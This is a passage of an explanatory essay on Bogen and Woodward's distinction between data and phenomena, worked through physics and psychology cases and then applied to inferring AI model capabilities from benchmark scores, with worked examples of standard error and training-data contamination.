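# Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena, and how to use it in reading AI evidence

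## What Bogen and Woodward meant by data and phenomena

In the philosophy of science, the distinction between data and phenomena separates the records an experiment produces from the stable features of the world that those records are evidence for. For example, thermometer readings are data that scientists can use to infer a phenomenon, the temperature at which lead melts. James Bogen and James Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, drew the distinction to correct a common view of what scientific theories explain. Their examples came from physics, neuroscience and psychology, and they did not discuss AI. But the distinction also applies when people conclude from a score or a log that a model can do mathematics or break into a computer network, as readers of AI news often see them do.

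A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to test and compare AI models. A transcript is the record of what a model wrote and did in a test or in use, sometimes including its written reasoning. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, as opposed to what it did on one occasion.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, so a model that scores highly on a set of mathematics problems counts as able to reason mathematically. Hardly anyone outside the field cares about the score itself. In Kearns's example, people want to know whether the system can do the mathematics needed to file their taxes. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Transcript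 analysis for AI agent evaluations* that average pass rates can hide important nuances. Its tests also produce thousands of transcripts. A transcript holds far more detail than a pass rate, but it raises the same difficulty because it too is a record of particular attempts.

Some of the AI literature already uses the philosophers' term "phenomenon". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, has a codebook entry for the phenomenon that each benchmark is supposed to measure. Bogen and Woodward use the term as part of an argument, which is easiest to follow through their example of lead.

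### The melting point of lead

Bogen and Woodward attacked the view that scientific theories predict and explain what people observe, with the senses alone or with instruments. The logical positivists, a philosophical movement of the early twentieth century, gave this view a strict form. They held that a theory contains terms for unobservable things, that "correspondence rules" connect those terms to an observational vocabulary, and that scientists test the theory by deducing sentences about what an observer should find. Few philosophers still defended this strict version by 1988, but Bogen and Woodward thought philosophers still relied on the underlying idea. Even sharp critics of positivism argued that electrons are real by trying to show that we can observe them, which is an odd strategy unless observability is what counts.

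Bogen and Woodward's main example comes from *The Structure of Science* (1961), where the philosopher Ernest Nagel offered "lead melts at 327 degrees C" as a law about observable things. They replied that nobody observes this. In the measurement they describe, the experimenter puts a little powdered metal in a thin glass tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and takes a reading on seeing the colour change that marks the start of melting. Repeated readings differ, even with good equipment and the same sample, because there is always some space between the metal and the sensor, and no observer catches the exact moment.

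Suppose four readings come out at 327.1, 327.9, 327.3 and 327.7 °C. Their mean is 327.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.37. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of four gives a standard error of about 0.18, which estimates how much the mean would vary if the experimenter repeated the whole series. The experimenter would then report a melting point of 327.5 ± 0.18 °C. This result is inferred from the four readings, not observed, since no reading equals 327.5 and nothing the experimenter saw corresponds to the 0.18.

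Bogen and Woodward list the usual assumptions this inference needs: the small disturbances act independently, are roughly equal in size, raise the reading as often as they lower it, and add together. If these assumptions hold, the readings follow a roughly normal distribution and their mean is a good estimate of the true value, though it will match exactly only by luck.

Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, a restatement and defence of the distinction, put the matter in a formula:

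d_i = f(M, u_i)

Here d_i is the i-th reading, so d_1 is 327.1 and d_4 is 327.7. M is the true melting point, which has no index because it is the same for every reading. u_i stands for everything else that affected the i-th reading, such as an impurity in the powder or the observer's delay. The function f describes how M and u_i combine to produce the reading. In the simplest case f is addition, so d_i = M + u_i, and the mean of the readings is M plus the mean of the disturbances. When the disturbances are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, their mean tends towards zero as readings accumulate. The experimenter can therefore estimate M without knowing any of the individual u_i.

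Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same in every reading. If the thermometer always reads half a degree too high, the mean is also half a degree too high, but the same formula still gives a standard error of 0.18 because the scatter is unchanged.

Tests of AI models give scattered readings too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, recommends several trials of each task because a model's outputs vary between runs. The comparison with lead is not Anthropic's, and it holds only partly. Repeated trials average out the variation between runs, but they don't correct a mistake in the answer key, which is present in every run.

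### Three levels, and two kinds of mistake

Nagel had two levels, theory and observation, but Bogen and Woodward have three: data, phenomena and theory. Data are evidence for claims about phenomena, and facts about phenomena are evidence for general theories. The theories explain the phenomena. For example, a theory of the structure of lead explains why the metal melts at about 327 °C. It could not explain why the second reading was 327.9, because that reading also depended on the tube, the sensor and the observer.

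Their example of solar neutrinos has the same structure, with much more apparatus. Physicists buried a vat of cleaning fluid a mile under the Black Hills. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, but a few of those arriving from the sun's core reacted with chlorine in the fluid to make radioactive argon. The physicists flushed the argon out with helium and measured its radiation with Geiger counters, which produced flashes, known as "splodges", on a screen. The splodges are the data, and the rate at which the sun emits neutrinos is the phenomenon. A theory of nuclear reactions in the sun is expected to explain that rate, but not individual splodges.

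Woodward's *Data and Phenomena* (1989) described phenomena as relatively stable and general features of the world. A phenomenon recurs, or an experimenter can make it recur, in different settings. Different procedures can detect it even when they yield quite different data. This is why scientists seldom copy an old experiment exactly. They build a better one, get different data, and still regard the result as a replication because they were looking for the same phenomenon.

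Woodward also contrasted mistakes about data with mistakes about phenomena. Mistakes about data are mostly simple, such as misreading a dial, transposing two digits in a notebook, or committing fraud. Mistakes about phenomena are subtler. The record is accurate, but some other factor produced it, the statistical analysis was wrong, or the effect is an artifact of the detection method. Woodward did not apply this contrast to AI, but there it means that a benchmark score can be correct while the claim about the model's capability is false, and rechecking the arithmetic will not reveal the error.

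### Why theories explain phenomena and leave the data alone

One might object that the theory of lead is incomplete, and that the four readings would follow if we added theories of thermometers, glass tubes and human reaction times. Bogen and Woodward answer that a good scientific explanation, of the kind they call systematic explanation, has to meet two requirements.

An explanation must show in detail how the fact being explained depends on laws or mechanisms. It is true that gases roughly obey the Charles–Boyle law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, because of the way their molecules interact, but saying so explains very little. Maxwell and Boltzmann explained much more by deriving an approximation to the law from assumptions about the distribution of molecular velocities and the laws governing collisions. Where no such derivation is available, tracing a mechanism can also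 provide an explanation. In an example from Woodward's 1989 paper, biologists can show how particular changes in the structure of haemoglobin change the amount of oxygen that blood carries.

A systematic explanation should also unify different phenomena. The wave theory of light gained acceptance in the nineteenth century by explaining reflection, refraction, diffraction, polarization and the aberration of starlight with a few basic assumptions.

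Data do badly on both counts. Bogen and Woodward discuss Brenda Milner and Hans-Lukas Teuber's research on the frontal lobes of the brain, which illustrates this well and is closer to AI testing than anything in particle physics. Milner studied patients after surgery, Teuber studied patients with gunshot wounds, and both compared them with healthy people on tasks such as sorting cards. Their data were test scores, along with surgeons' drawings in Milner's case and skull X-rays in Teuber's. Milner concluded that frontal damage makes it hard to abandon a strategy that has stopped working. Teuber concluded that it disturbs the coordination of movement and perception. Either effect would be a phenomenon and ought to show up in a wide range of everyday behaviour.

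One patient's score depended on the injury, but also on the patient's interest and willingness to cooperate, the habits of the person who gave and marked the test, and the design of the test itself. The drawings depended on what a surgeon remembered of an operation. An explanation of the patient's score would be long and specific to one testing session. Little of it would apply to the next patient, and most of it would have to change if the test were different. For many of these causes, nobody has the facts that a detailed derivation would need, and a scientist who did have them would learn little about frontal lobes from deriving the score.

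Good work also produces messy data, because data have to be accessible to human senses, plentiful enough for statistics, and easy for other people to classify and check. Milner and Teuber used standardized tests like the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for that reason, though the resulting data arise only in a contrived setting. People who build AI benchmarks make much the same tradeoff. Fixed questions and a fixed marking scheme let anyone rerun the test, but also make the score depend on those questions and that scheme.

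Bogen and Woodward accept that we can explain an outcome by naming a single cause and leaving the rest unspecified, as we often do in ordinary speech. They call this a singular causal explanation, and an example is saying that a reading came out near 327 because lead melts near 327. They even think it probably correct that data are evidence for a phenomenon only if the phenomenon was among the causes of the data. But they deny that naming this one cause gives a systematic explanation of the data, or that a scientist needs a systematic explanation before trusting the data.

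After this concession, the thesis is only that theories do not explain data in full and general detail, which sounds almost obvious rather than startling. The narrower thesis still has consequences. If reliability depended on a full causal account of the readings, a new theory of heat or glass would put the melting point of lead in doubt. But Bogen and Woodward point out that established phenomena usually survive such changes of theory.

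### Theory-ladenness and the question of what we can see

In 1988, much philosophical discussion of evidence concerned theory-ladenness, the thesis that what scientists observe, or report observing, depends on the theories they hold. Thomas Kuhn wrote that Aristotle, looking at a swinging stone, saw constrained fall where Galileo saw a pendulum. Norwood Hanson held that a trained microbiologist may report seeing a cell organ where others would report much less. The thesis suggests an objection to the distinction between data and phenomena, that data and claims about phenomena may both be just observation reports, differing only in how much they depend on theory.

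Bogen and Woodward reply that nobody perceives phenomena such as the neutrino flux, under any theory. The experimenter in the Black Hills looks at splodges. Neutrinos are among the distant causes of the splodges, but seeing an effect is not the same as seeing its cause. Bogen and Woodward remark that nobody can see their grandfathers by looking at the two of them. Neutrinos also pass straight through the eye. A physicist's training may well affect how the splodges look, but it does not make the flux visible.

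Their deeper complaint is that the debate is about the wrong question. Even if psychologists and philosophers settled everything about perception, including whether the experimenter really sees lead melt at 327 °C or only sees a column of mercury level with a mark, we would be no closer to knowing whether four readings justify a claim about the melting point. That depends on the sources of error and on the statistics. In a 1992 follow-up, *Observations, Theories and the Evolution of the Human Spirit*, Bogen and Woodward argued that the standard discussions go wrong from the start by treating evidence as a stock of perceptions, or reports of perceptions, in the form of sentences. Much scientific evidence, such as a photograph or a trace from a particle detector, is neither a perception nor a sentence.

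Expectation does sometimes corrupt observation, as Kuhn worried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026), which Bogen co-wrote, describes how Arthur Worthington began studying the splashes of falling drops in 1875. He drew what he saw by the light of a flash, and he drew the splashes as symmetrical. In 1894 he turned to photography, which corrected the error by showing that the splashes were irregular. When he went back to his old drawings, he found that he had recorded some irregular splashes and dismissed them as accidents.

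The reply seems right to me about perception, but the evidence still depends on a good deal of theory. The mean of the four readings estimates the melting point only if certain assumptions about error are true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any use of a thermometer rests on claims about thermometers that the user may never have considered. The important questions are whether those assumptions are true and whether they settle the result in advance. In an example the entry takes from Woodward's 2011 paper, Robert Millikan assumed that charge comes in equal units when he measured the electron's charge with drops of oil, yet his experiment could have shown that it does not.

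The disagreement with Bas van Fraassen is also about observability, but it concerns what we are entitled to believe. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that to accept a theory is to believe only that it is "empirically adequate", meaning that it agrees with whatever is observable. By observable, van Fraassen means visible to creatures like us if we were suitably placed. The moons of Jupiter count as observable because astronauts could see them from close up, but microscopic things do not. Bogen and Woodward accept that a good theory must be empirically adequate, but they take this to mean that it must agree with the phenomena, most of which nobody observes. If it had to agree with what is observed, a theory of lead would have to fit the four scattered readings. And if data and careful analysis can justify belief in an unobservable phenomenon such as the neutrino flux, it is hard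 to see why they could not justify belief in electrons.

Bogen and Woodward do not present this as a proof of scientific realism, and they allow that some other kind of anti-realist might accommodate the distinction. Bogen (2009), in *'Saving the Phenomena' and Saving the Phenomena*, went further and called this sort of empiricism unfaithful to scientific practice and epistemically imprudent. However, van Fraassen can answer the lead example more easily than the neutrino example, because one can watch a piece of lead melt. A defender could say that empirical adequacy concerns such events and was never meant to cover every stray reading.

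### What Woodward withdrew in 2011

The 1988 paper claims that theories typically do not explain what we observe, that data typically cannot be predicted, and that phenomena in most cases cannot be observed. These are claims about frequency across the whole of science, and a handful of case studies cannot establish them. Woodward gave them up. The argument requires only that scientists can establish a phenomenon, and in important cases have done so, without a systematic explanation of their data.

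The weaker claim also allows that scientists sometimes have to explain data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of noise in sensitive electronics. Thermal noise comes from the warmth of the instrument, and cooling reduces it. Shot noise arises because light arrives in separate photons, and the remedy is to collect more light. An experimenter needs to know which kind is spoiling the data to decide what to do next. Outliers also need explaining. Millikan wrote "Publish" beside the data from one oil drop, then calculated a value for the charge that disagreed with his others, wrote "Won't work", and left the drop out without ever giving a reason. He should have explained what went wrong with that drop, even if theories generally explain phenomena rather than data.

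Woodward also withdrew the claim that phenomena are typically unobservable. The claim had helped in arguing against Kuhn and van Fraassen, but the distinction between data and phenomena never depended on it. The melting point of lead is a phenomenon, whether or not anyone can observe it directly, because it recurs wherever there is lead under the right conditions and because different instruments can detect it. Someone who sees something striking in a test tube or a transcript still has to find out whether it would happen again under other conditions.

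## How to tell whether data are evidence for a phenomenon

Bogen and Woodward describe several checks that scientists use to judge whether data are reliable, but offer no single test. None of the checks requires a systematic explanation of the data, and Bogen and Woodward say the list is incomplete. A natural first check is whether other causes could have produced the same records.

### Stray neutrons at CERN

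Bogen and Woodward's main example is the discovery of weak neutral currents in 1973. The weak force is one of the four fundamental forces, and neutrinos interact with matter almost entirely through it. The leading theory of the 1960s allowed only weak interactions that move electric charge from one particle to another, called charged currents. A newer theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam also predicted neutral currents, which move no charge, and how common they should be relative to charged currents.

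At CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, experimenters fired neutrinos into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which electrically charged particles leave trails of bubbles. A neutrino has no charge and leaves no trail. When one struck a proton or neutron in the liquid, a photograph showed a short shower of tracks from the fragments. In a charged-current event, the neutrino also turned into a muon, which left a long straight track. In a neutral-current event, it remained a neutrino, so only the shower was visible. The experimenters therefore looked for showers without a muon track and found roughly 100 candidates in about 290,000 photographs.

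Neutrons could produce the same picture, which made them a confounder, a factor that can produce the same data as the phenomenon would. Some neutrinos hit the chamber and the surrounding equipment and released neutrons. Like neutrinos, neutrons have no charge, so a neutron that struck a particle in the liquid made a shower with no incoming trail and no muon. Nobody could calculate the number of neutrons from basic theory, because the physicists did not fully know the properties of the beam and the equipment, and because the calculation required a theory of the strong nuclear force that did not yet exist.

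Instead they estimated an upper limit on how many candidates neutrons could account for. They used thermodynamic arguments and Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to imitate the paths of many particles through the apparatus. Each estimate was open to doubt, but the estimates agreed well enough to establish a limit. As an invented example, if several estimates all put the neutrons' share below 40 out of 100 candidates, then at least 60 have some other cause, even if nobody can say which 60.

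The experimenters also looked at where the showers occurred. Neutrons seldom get far into the liquid, so their showers should cluster near the walls, but the candidates were spread fairly evenly through most of the chamber, including the centre. This argument doesn't require knowing how many neutrons there were.

Neither argument explains any individual photograph. Bogen and Woodward point out that someone can show that neutrons did not cause all the candidates without showing that they did not cause a particular one, such as the one in the 38th photograph. The arguments also did not settle the matter immediately. The simulations persuaded many of the experimenters but not all, and Woodward reports that different people found different evidence convincing.

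Keeping a confounder out is often better than estimating its size. Cosmic rays can make the same radioactive argon that solar neutrinos make, so the physicists put the vat of cleaning fluid a mile underground. On the surface, they could not in practice have corrected for the cosmic rays by calculation. Woodward also describes equipment that makes different causes leave different records. A particle that crosses a material faster than light travels in that material gives off a glow. Physicists can set up two counters that detect this glow, one filled with water and the other with carbon dioxide, so that at a given momentum pions set off both, kaons set off only the water counter, and protons set off neither.

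### Testing the instrument

An investigator also needs to know whether the instrument responds to what it is supposed to detect. In the 1920s, physicists in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about whether carbon atoms give off protons when alpha particles hit them. In both groups, observers watched a screen through a microscope and counted faint flashes. The Vienna group thought its observers could tell protons from alpha particles by the brightness of the flashes.

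The Cambridge group tested observers with sources whose properties it knew. The observers' counts tended to be wrong above 80 flashes a minute or below 10, and it seemed unlikely that anyone could reliably tell the two kinds of flash apart. James Chadwick, from Cambridge, then visited the Vienna laboratory, where three women did the counting. Without telling them, he removed the source of particles or blocked it with absorbing material, and they went on reporting flashes.

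Chadwick did not need to know how the eye works or why these observers made their mistakes. Scientists can likewise come to trust a good instrument before anyone understands how it works. Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber in 1952–53 and thought that electrostatic repulsion formed the bubbles. Physicists had been using the chamber for several years by 1958, when the correct explanation came: the passing particle deposits heat, which forms the bubbles.

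While Chadwick's test showed what observers reported when there was nothing to see, calibration tests whether an instrument finds something known to be there. Ray Davis, who ran the solar neutrino experiment, worried that his procedure might miss some of the argon atoms in the tank, which would make his estimate of the neutrino flux too low. To check this, he released a known number of argon atoms into the apparatus, roughly as many as he expected solar neutrinos to produce, and recovered them with the expected efficiency. The amount matters because a procedure that recovers a large quantity of argon might still lose a handful of atoms.

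### Sorting the records

Nobody could study all 290,000 bubble chamber photographs closely, so people with no training in physics scanned them for patterns they had learned to recognize. Junior physicists or computer programs then fitted particle paths to the tracks in the promising ones. Bogen and Woodward call this data reduction. The scanners did not need to understand the theory or the chamber, but their mistakes affected the result. Missing a faint muon track created a false candidate, and passing over a real candidate removed it from the evidence. Laboratories therefore measured each scanner's error rate.

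Later detectors did some of the sorting before recording anything. When CERN searched for the W boson, another particle that carries the weak force, its electronic detector kept only events in which particles came out with high momentum at right angles to the beam. Woodward notes that such a detector needs different checks from a bubble chamber. Physicists can't re-examine the events it discarded, as they can re-examine bubble chamber photographs when they doubt a scanner.

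### A second method, and how it nearly failed

A phenomenon should be detectable in more than one way, so a second method is a strong check. An American group at the National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois looked for neutral currents with electronic detectors instead of a bubble chamber. In the run that proved crucial, the group interpreted 8 of about 330 records as evidence for neutral currents.

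Woodward describes two changes of mind that this summary leaves out. The front of the American apparatus detected showers and the rear detected muons. A muon that flew off at a wide angle could miss the rear detector, making a charged-current event look like a neutral-current one. The group used simulations to estimate how often this happened and concluded that it had found neutral currents. Knowing that CERN was about to announce the same result also influenced its conclusion.

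Some members of the group distrusted the simulations. To catch more of the escaping muons, the group moved the rear detector closer and replaced four feet of iron shielding with 13 inches of steel. But the thinner shield also let fragments from the showers through to the rear detector, which registered them as muons, so neutral-current events looked like charged ones. The neutral currents seemed to disappear, and many in the group decided that they did not exist. A more careful analysis of this leakage, among other things, brought the group back to its first conclusion.

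The agreement between the laboratories is good evidence because the two machines were prone to different errors. But the American group knew what CERN had found, so the two groups' judgements were not fully independent. The episode also shows that a failed replication can be an artifact.

From 1969, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves as vibrations in large metal bars. He improved his apparatus for years, but the signal did not become clearer, and other groups with similar or more sensitive equipment found nothing. He also reported a signal when he compared his data with another group's, but he had misunderstood how the two sets of records were synchronized, and the comparison should have shown only noise. The LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves in 2015, but that does not make Weber's vibrations evidence for them.

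### Rejecting data without explaining them

Physicists could set Weber's claim aside without finding out what shook his bars. Bogen and Woodward make the same point about parapsychologists, who offer experimental data as evidence for telepathy and telekinesis. Critics reply that the experiments do not rule out fraud or unconscious cues, that the randomization and statistics are often poor, and that the effects shrink or disappear under stricter controls. The critics usually cannot show that anyone cheated in a particular experiment, or how.

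The sociologist Trevor Pinch objected that parapsychologists at least have a unified explanation of their results, while their critics attribute different results to fraud, cues or chance, often without independent evidence for any of them. This would be a serious objection if science had to explain data. Bogen and Woodward answer that only phenomena need a systematic explanation, and that until reliable experiments establish telepathy, there is no such phenomenon to explain. A critic can therefore be right to reject the results as evidence of telepathy without knowing what produced them.

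This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it could make scepticism too easy. A critic can always name another possible cause that an experiment did not exclude, and some CERN physicists remained unconvinced by the simulations. Bogen and Woodward give no rule for when an investigator has excluded enough causes. Their examples suggest that a critic should at least name a cause that could plausibly have produced the data, as neutrons could at CERN, and that the investigator then has to address it.

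### What the step from data to phenomenon assumes

In his 2011 restatement, Woodward gave the general form of the inference:

evidence + substantive empirical assumptions → conclusion about a phenomenon

A conclusion about a phenomenon goes beyond the data, so justifying it also requires assumptions. These are "substantive" because they are claims about the world that could be false. At CERN, the evidence was about 100 showers without muons, spread through the chamber. The physicists assumed, among other things, that neutrons rarely reach the centre of the chamber, that the different estimates of the background did not share one large mistake, and that the scanners had not missed many muon tracks. They concluded that neutral currents had caused at least some of the showers.

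Woodward also uses the schema to answer the philosopher Samuel Schindler, who accused him and Bogen of inferring phenomena from data without theory. Woodward replied that the inference always needs assumptions beyond the data, and that theory can supply some of them. But these assumptions need not systematically explain the data.

Schindler (2011) went further in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction*, arguing that scientists may ignore data that look irrelevant from their theoretical perspective, and that the theory they are testing can be critical in judging whether data are reliable. He thinks Bogen and Woodward's account can't accommodate either point.

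The neutral-current experiments give this charge some support. The argument from the position of the showers relied on what physicists knew about neutrons, not on the Weinberg–Salam theory. But that theory was why physicists had become so interested in showers without muons, and they used the simulations partly to check whether the ratio of neutral to charged events differed from the expected one. Comparing a result with a prediction is circular only if the experimenters declare their equipment faulty because the prediction failed. The Americans did not do that at first, since they accepted that the neutral-current signal had disappeared. Still, people may look harder for faults when a result disappoints them, and the schema does not prevent this, because it only requires them to defend the assumptions they end up with.

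### McAllister's objection: infinitely many patterns

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, argued against the idea that phenomena are there to be found. Woodward had written that to detect a phenomenon is to identify a stable pattern in a sea of noise. McAllister's argument starts from the mathematical fact that any data set D can be written as the sum of any pattern A of the same length and a remainder R_A, so that D = A + R_A. The same data set can also be written as D = B + R_B for another pattern B, and so on without end.

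McAllister uses the melting of lead as an example. The numbers here are the four readings given earlier, and the alternating pattern is invented:

| Reading (°C) | Constant pattern | Noise | Alternating pattern | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327.1 | 327.5 | −0.4 | 327.2 | −0.1 |
| 327.9 | 327.5 | +0.4 | 327.8 | +0.1 |
| 327.3 | 327.5 | −0.2 | 327.2 | +0.1 |
| 327.7 | 327.5 | +0.2 | 327.8 | −0.1 |

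The alternating pattern fits the four readings better than the constant one does. The readings are themselves a third pattern, which leaves no noise. McAllister asks why only the constant pattern should correspond to a phenomenon.

McAllister argues that stability or simplicity cannot settle which patterns in a data set count as phenomena, because infinitely many patterns have any such property to the required degree. Bogen and Woodward would also need a limit on the noise. If the limit is zero, the only pattern left is the data set itself, which they say theories do not explain. If it is higher, somebody has to choose it. They cannot say that the right patterns are the ones scientific theories explain, because they introduced phenomena to say what theories explain. McAllister concludes that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena. For Kepler, the phenomenon of planetary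 orbits was an ellipse with a certain amount of noise, and for Newton it was a more complicated curve with less noise.

Woodward replies that an investigator's interests determine which question to ask, but not whether the assumptions behind the answer are true. One physicist may want the melting point at normal pressure and another may want to know how it changes with pressure, but whether the errors in the readings are independent does not depend on what either of them wants. If two people took turns with the thermometer, the alternating pattern might come from a difference in their reaction times. The laboratory can check this by having one person take all the readings, but nobody can decide whether the alternation will continue.

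In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) repeats the objection and responds to this kind of test. He argues that if the alternation fades in the new readings, the alternating pattern is still in them, with more noise, and that calling it unreal for that reason means choosing a noise limit again. He also rejects the suggestion that real patterns are those that shorten the description of the data. How much a pattern shortens the description depends on what else affected the data, so changing those other causes can make a spurious pattern shorten it more than a real one does.

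His conclusion has changed, however. In 1997 he held that investigators decide which patterns are phenomena. In 2026 he holds that every pattern is evidence of some structure in the world, and that investigators only decide which to study. His main example is sea level, which varies for several reasons. The sea surface is about 20 kilometres farther from the earth's centre at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity is uneven, and tides and currents add smaller differences. Data that are noise for one purpose can be evidence for another. Astronomers studying starlight disregarded the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their records, but Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

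These examples support Woodward's view at least as much as McAllister's. Oceanographers have reasons, beyond the shape of the map, for thinking that rotation and gravity affect the sea. A pattern drawn at random across the same map would have no such support. McAllister would say that some combination of causes must have produced it too, but nobody could work out from that what would make the pattern change or where else to look for it.

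This reply does not fully answer McAllister. Investigators learned from earlier data that errors are usually independent, or that neutrons stay near the walls, and he can ask how they picked the right patterns out of those data. Woodward can say that each assumption is testable, but every test relies on further assumptions. He also gives no measure of how stable a pattern has to be to count as a phenomenon, so his account does not settle whether Kepler's ellipse or Newton's curve is the phenomenon. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the world contains a short, definite list of phenomena, though it matters little to someone measuring the melting point of lead.

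Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion of a scientific phenomenon*, rejects the argument's premise that phenomena are always patterns in data. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found that the star 51 Pegasi moves towards and away from the Earth in a regular cycle, and inferred that a planet was orbiting it. The data points follow a smooth wave, but astronomers wanted to explain the planet. A pulsating star could have produced the same wave, and a different method would have detected the same planet through different patterns.

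Apel is right that choosing a curve does not settle whether there is a planet, since astronomers also had to rule out pulsation, much as CERN had to rule out neutrons. But they first had to decide that the wave was worth explaining, and McAllister's question about patterns still applies to that step. Apel allows that what scientists call a "phenomenon" depends on context, since they apply the word to claims they already have good reason to accept, but the planet's existence does not depend on what they call it.

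### Are sample and population enough?

In *Data and Phenomena* (2000), Bruce Glymour argued that both McAllister and Bogen and Woodward were wrong, in their dispute, to think that science needs a distinction between data and phenomena. As Apel summarizes his argument, statisticians already distinguish a sample from the population it comes from. The mean of four readings is a fact about a sample and the melting point is a fact about the population, so "data" and "phenomena" are just new names for an existing distinction.

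Apel answers that this assumes phenomena are patterns, which the example of the planet shows to be false. He admits that his answer works only if Bogen and Woodward meant to describe how scientists use the word "phenomenon". If they were introducing their own technical term, Glymour might be right to question whether anyone needs it.

The melting-point example suggests a reply that does not depend on how anyone uses the word. If the population is all the readings that could ever come from the thermometer that always reads half a degree too high, a large enough sample will estimate the population's mean as precisely as anyone likes, but that mean is not the melting point of lead. The Vienna observers could likewise have counted flashes for years and learned only how many flashes they tended to report.

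Glymour could define the population more carefully, as the readings that accurate thermometers would give. But then someone has to find out whether this thermometer is accurate, and they would need to calibrate it or use a different instrument, not just take more readings from it. The distinction between sample and population is mostly enough when the only worry is that a few cases may not represent the rest, as in an opinion poll whose respondents all answer truthfully, but it helps much less when the measurement itself may be wrong.

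## How to get from a benchmark score to a claim about capability

A benchmark score summarizes data, so getting from the score to a claim about capability takes further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. This has the same form as Woodward's schema, although Freiesleben and Zezulka took it from the theory of psychological testing. They cite Bogen and Woodward's 1988 paper only in passing, and note that the philosophical literature on data has not dealt with benchmarking.

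They advise evaluators to define the conclusion they want, state the conditions it requires, look for evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to fit that evidence. Their advice and Bogen and Woodward's together come to six steps, though neither source gives this list: name the capability, list what else could affect the score, estimate the random error, look for bias, compare results from a different kind of test, and limit the claim to what the evaluator tested.

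### Naming the capability

Suppose someone claims that a model can add two-digit numbers. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) ask what would make such a claim true. One right answer is not enough, since a program that printed random characters would occasionally print the right sum. Nor does a single failure refute the claim, because a model may fail with one wording of a request and succeed with another.

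A long run of right answers can come from something other than the capability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen all of these vases before and remembered which were which. Or the forgeries may happen to be in worse condition, and he is sorting by condition. In either case he would do badly with a new set of vases.

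They therefore define a model as able to do something if there are background conditions, such as a way of wording the request, under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Trying in this sense doesn't require a mind. A model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding.

One way to test whether a model is adding is to change the question. If it is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" Suppose a user tells the model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would also give it for 24 + 34, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

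The definition is lenient because it requires only one set of conditions in which the model succeeds. An ordinary user may never find the wording that works. Evaluators must also discard outputs where the model was not trying, which could become an excuse for discarding failures. Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to decide in advance how they will test whether the model was trying, and they accept that the evidence is weaker when few attempts remain. They also distinguish a general ability from what a model can do in the setting where people will use it. Anyone making a claim about capability should say which of the two they mean.

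Benchmark papers often leave the step from score to capability unfinished. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 reviewers examined 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but roughly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

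The review does not cite Bogen and Woodward. It uses "phenomenon" to mean an abstract concept that a benchmark's designers turn into tasks and a scoring rule, whereas Bogen and Woodward use it to mean a stable feature of the world. Someone could define "general reasoning" carefully and still find that no single stable feature of the models corresponds to it.

### Listing what else could move the score

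Many things besides the capability affect a score. The reviewers found that 21% of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which can be hard for a model to produce. About 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination (test items appearing in the model's training data) more likely. The choice of items matters too. An exam that bans calculators will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger ones.

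Whether something counts as a confounder depends on the claim. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. They ran each AI agent, a model equipped with tools, on the problems once with web search and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with web search and 46 without. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, so the small difference suggests that the model had memorized the formulas.

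Those memorized formulas are a confounder for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can work out physics from first principles, but not for the claim that it can do the calculations physicists need. Remembering formulas is part of that second ability, as it is for a human expert. Remembering the answer to a test problem would undermine both claims. Chandra and colleagues found no public answers when they ran the test, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the answers could still have leaked.

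### Random error and bias in one score

The difference between random error and bias is easiest to see in an invented example. A model answers 400 of 500 items correctly, a score of 80%. If the items are independent, the standard error of a proportion p from n items is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. An evaluator who stopped there would report a score of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

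Now suppose 100 of the items were in the model's training data and the model answered all of them correctly. It answered 300 of the other 400 correctly, or 75%.

| Items | Correct | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 400 | 80% | 1.8 points |
| 50,000 in the same mix | 40,000 | 80% | 0.18 points |
| The 400 unseen items | 300 | 75% | 2.2 points |

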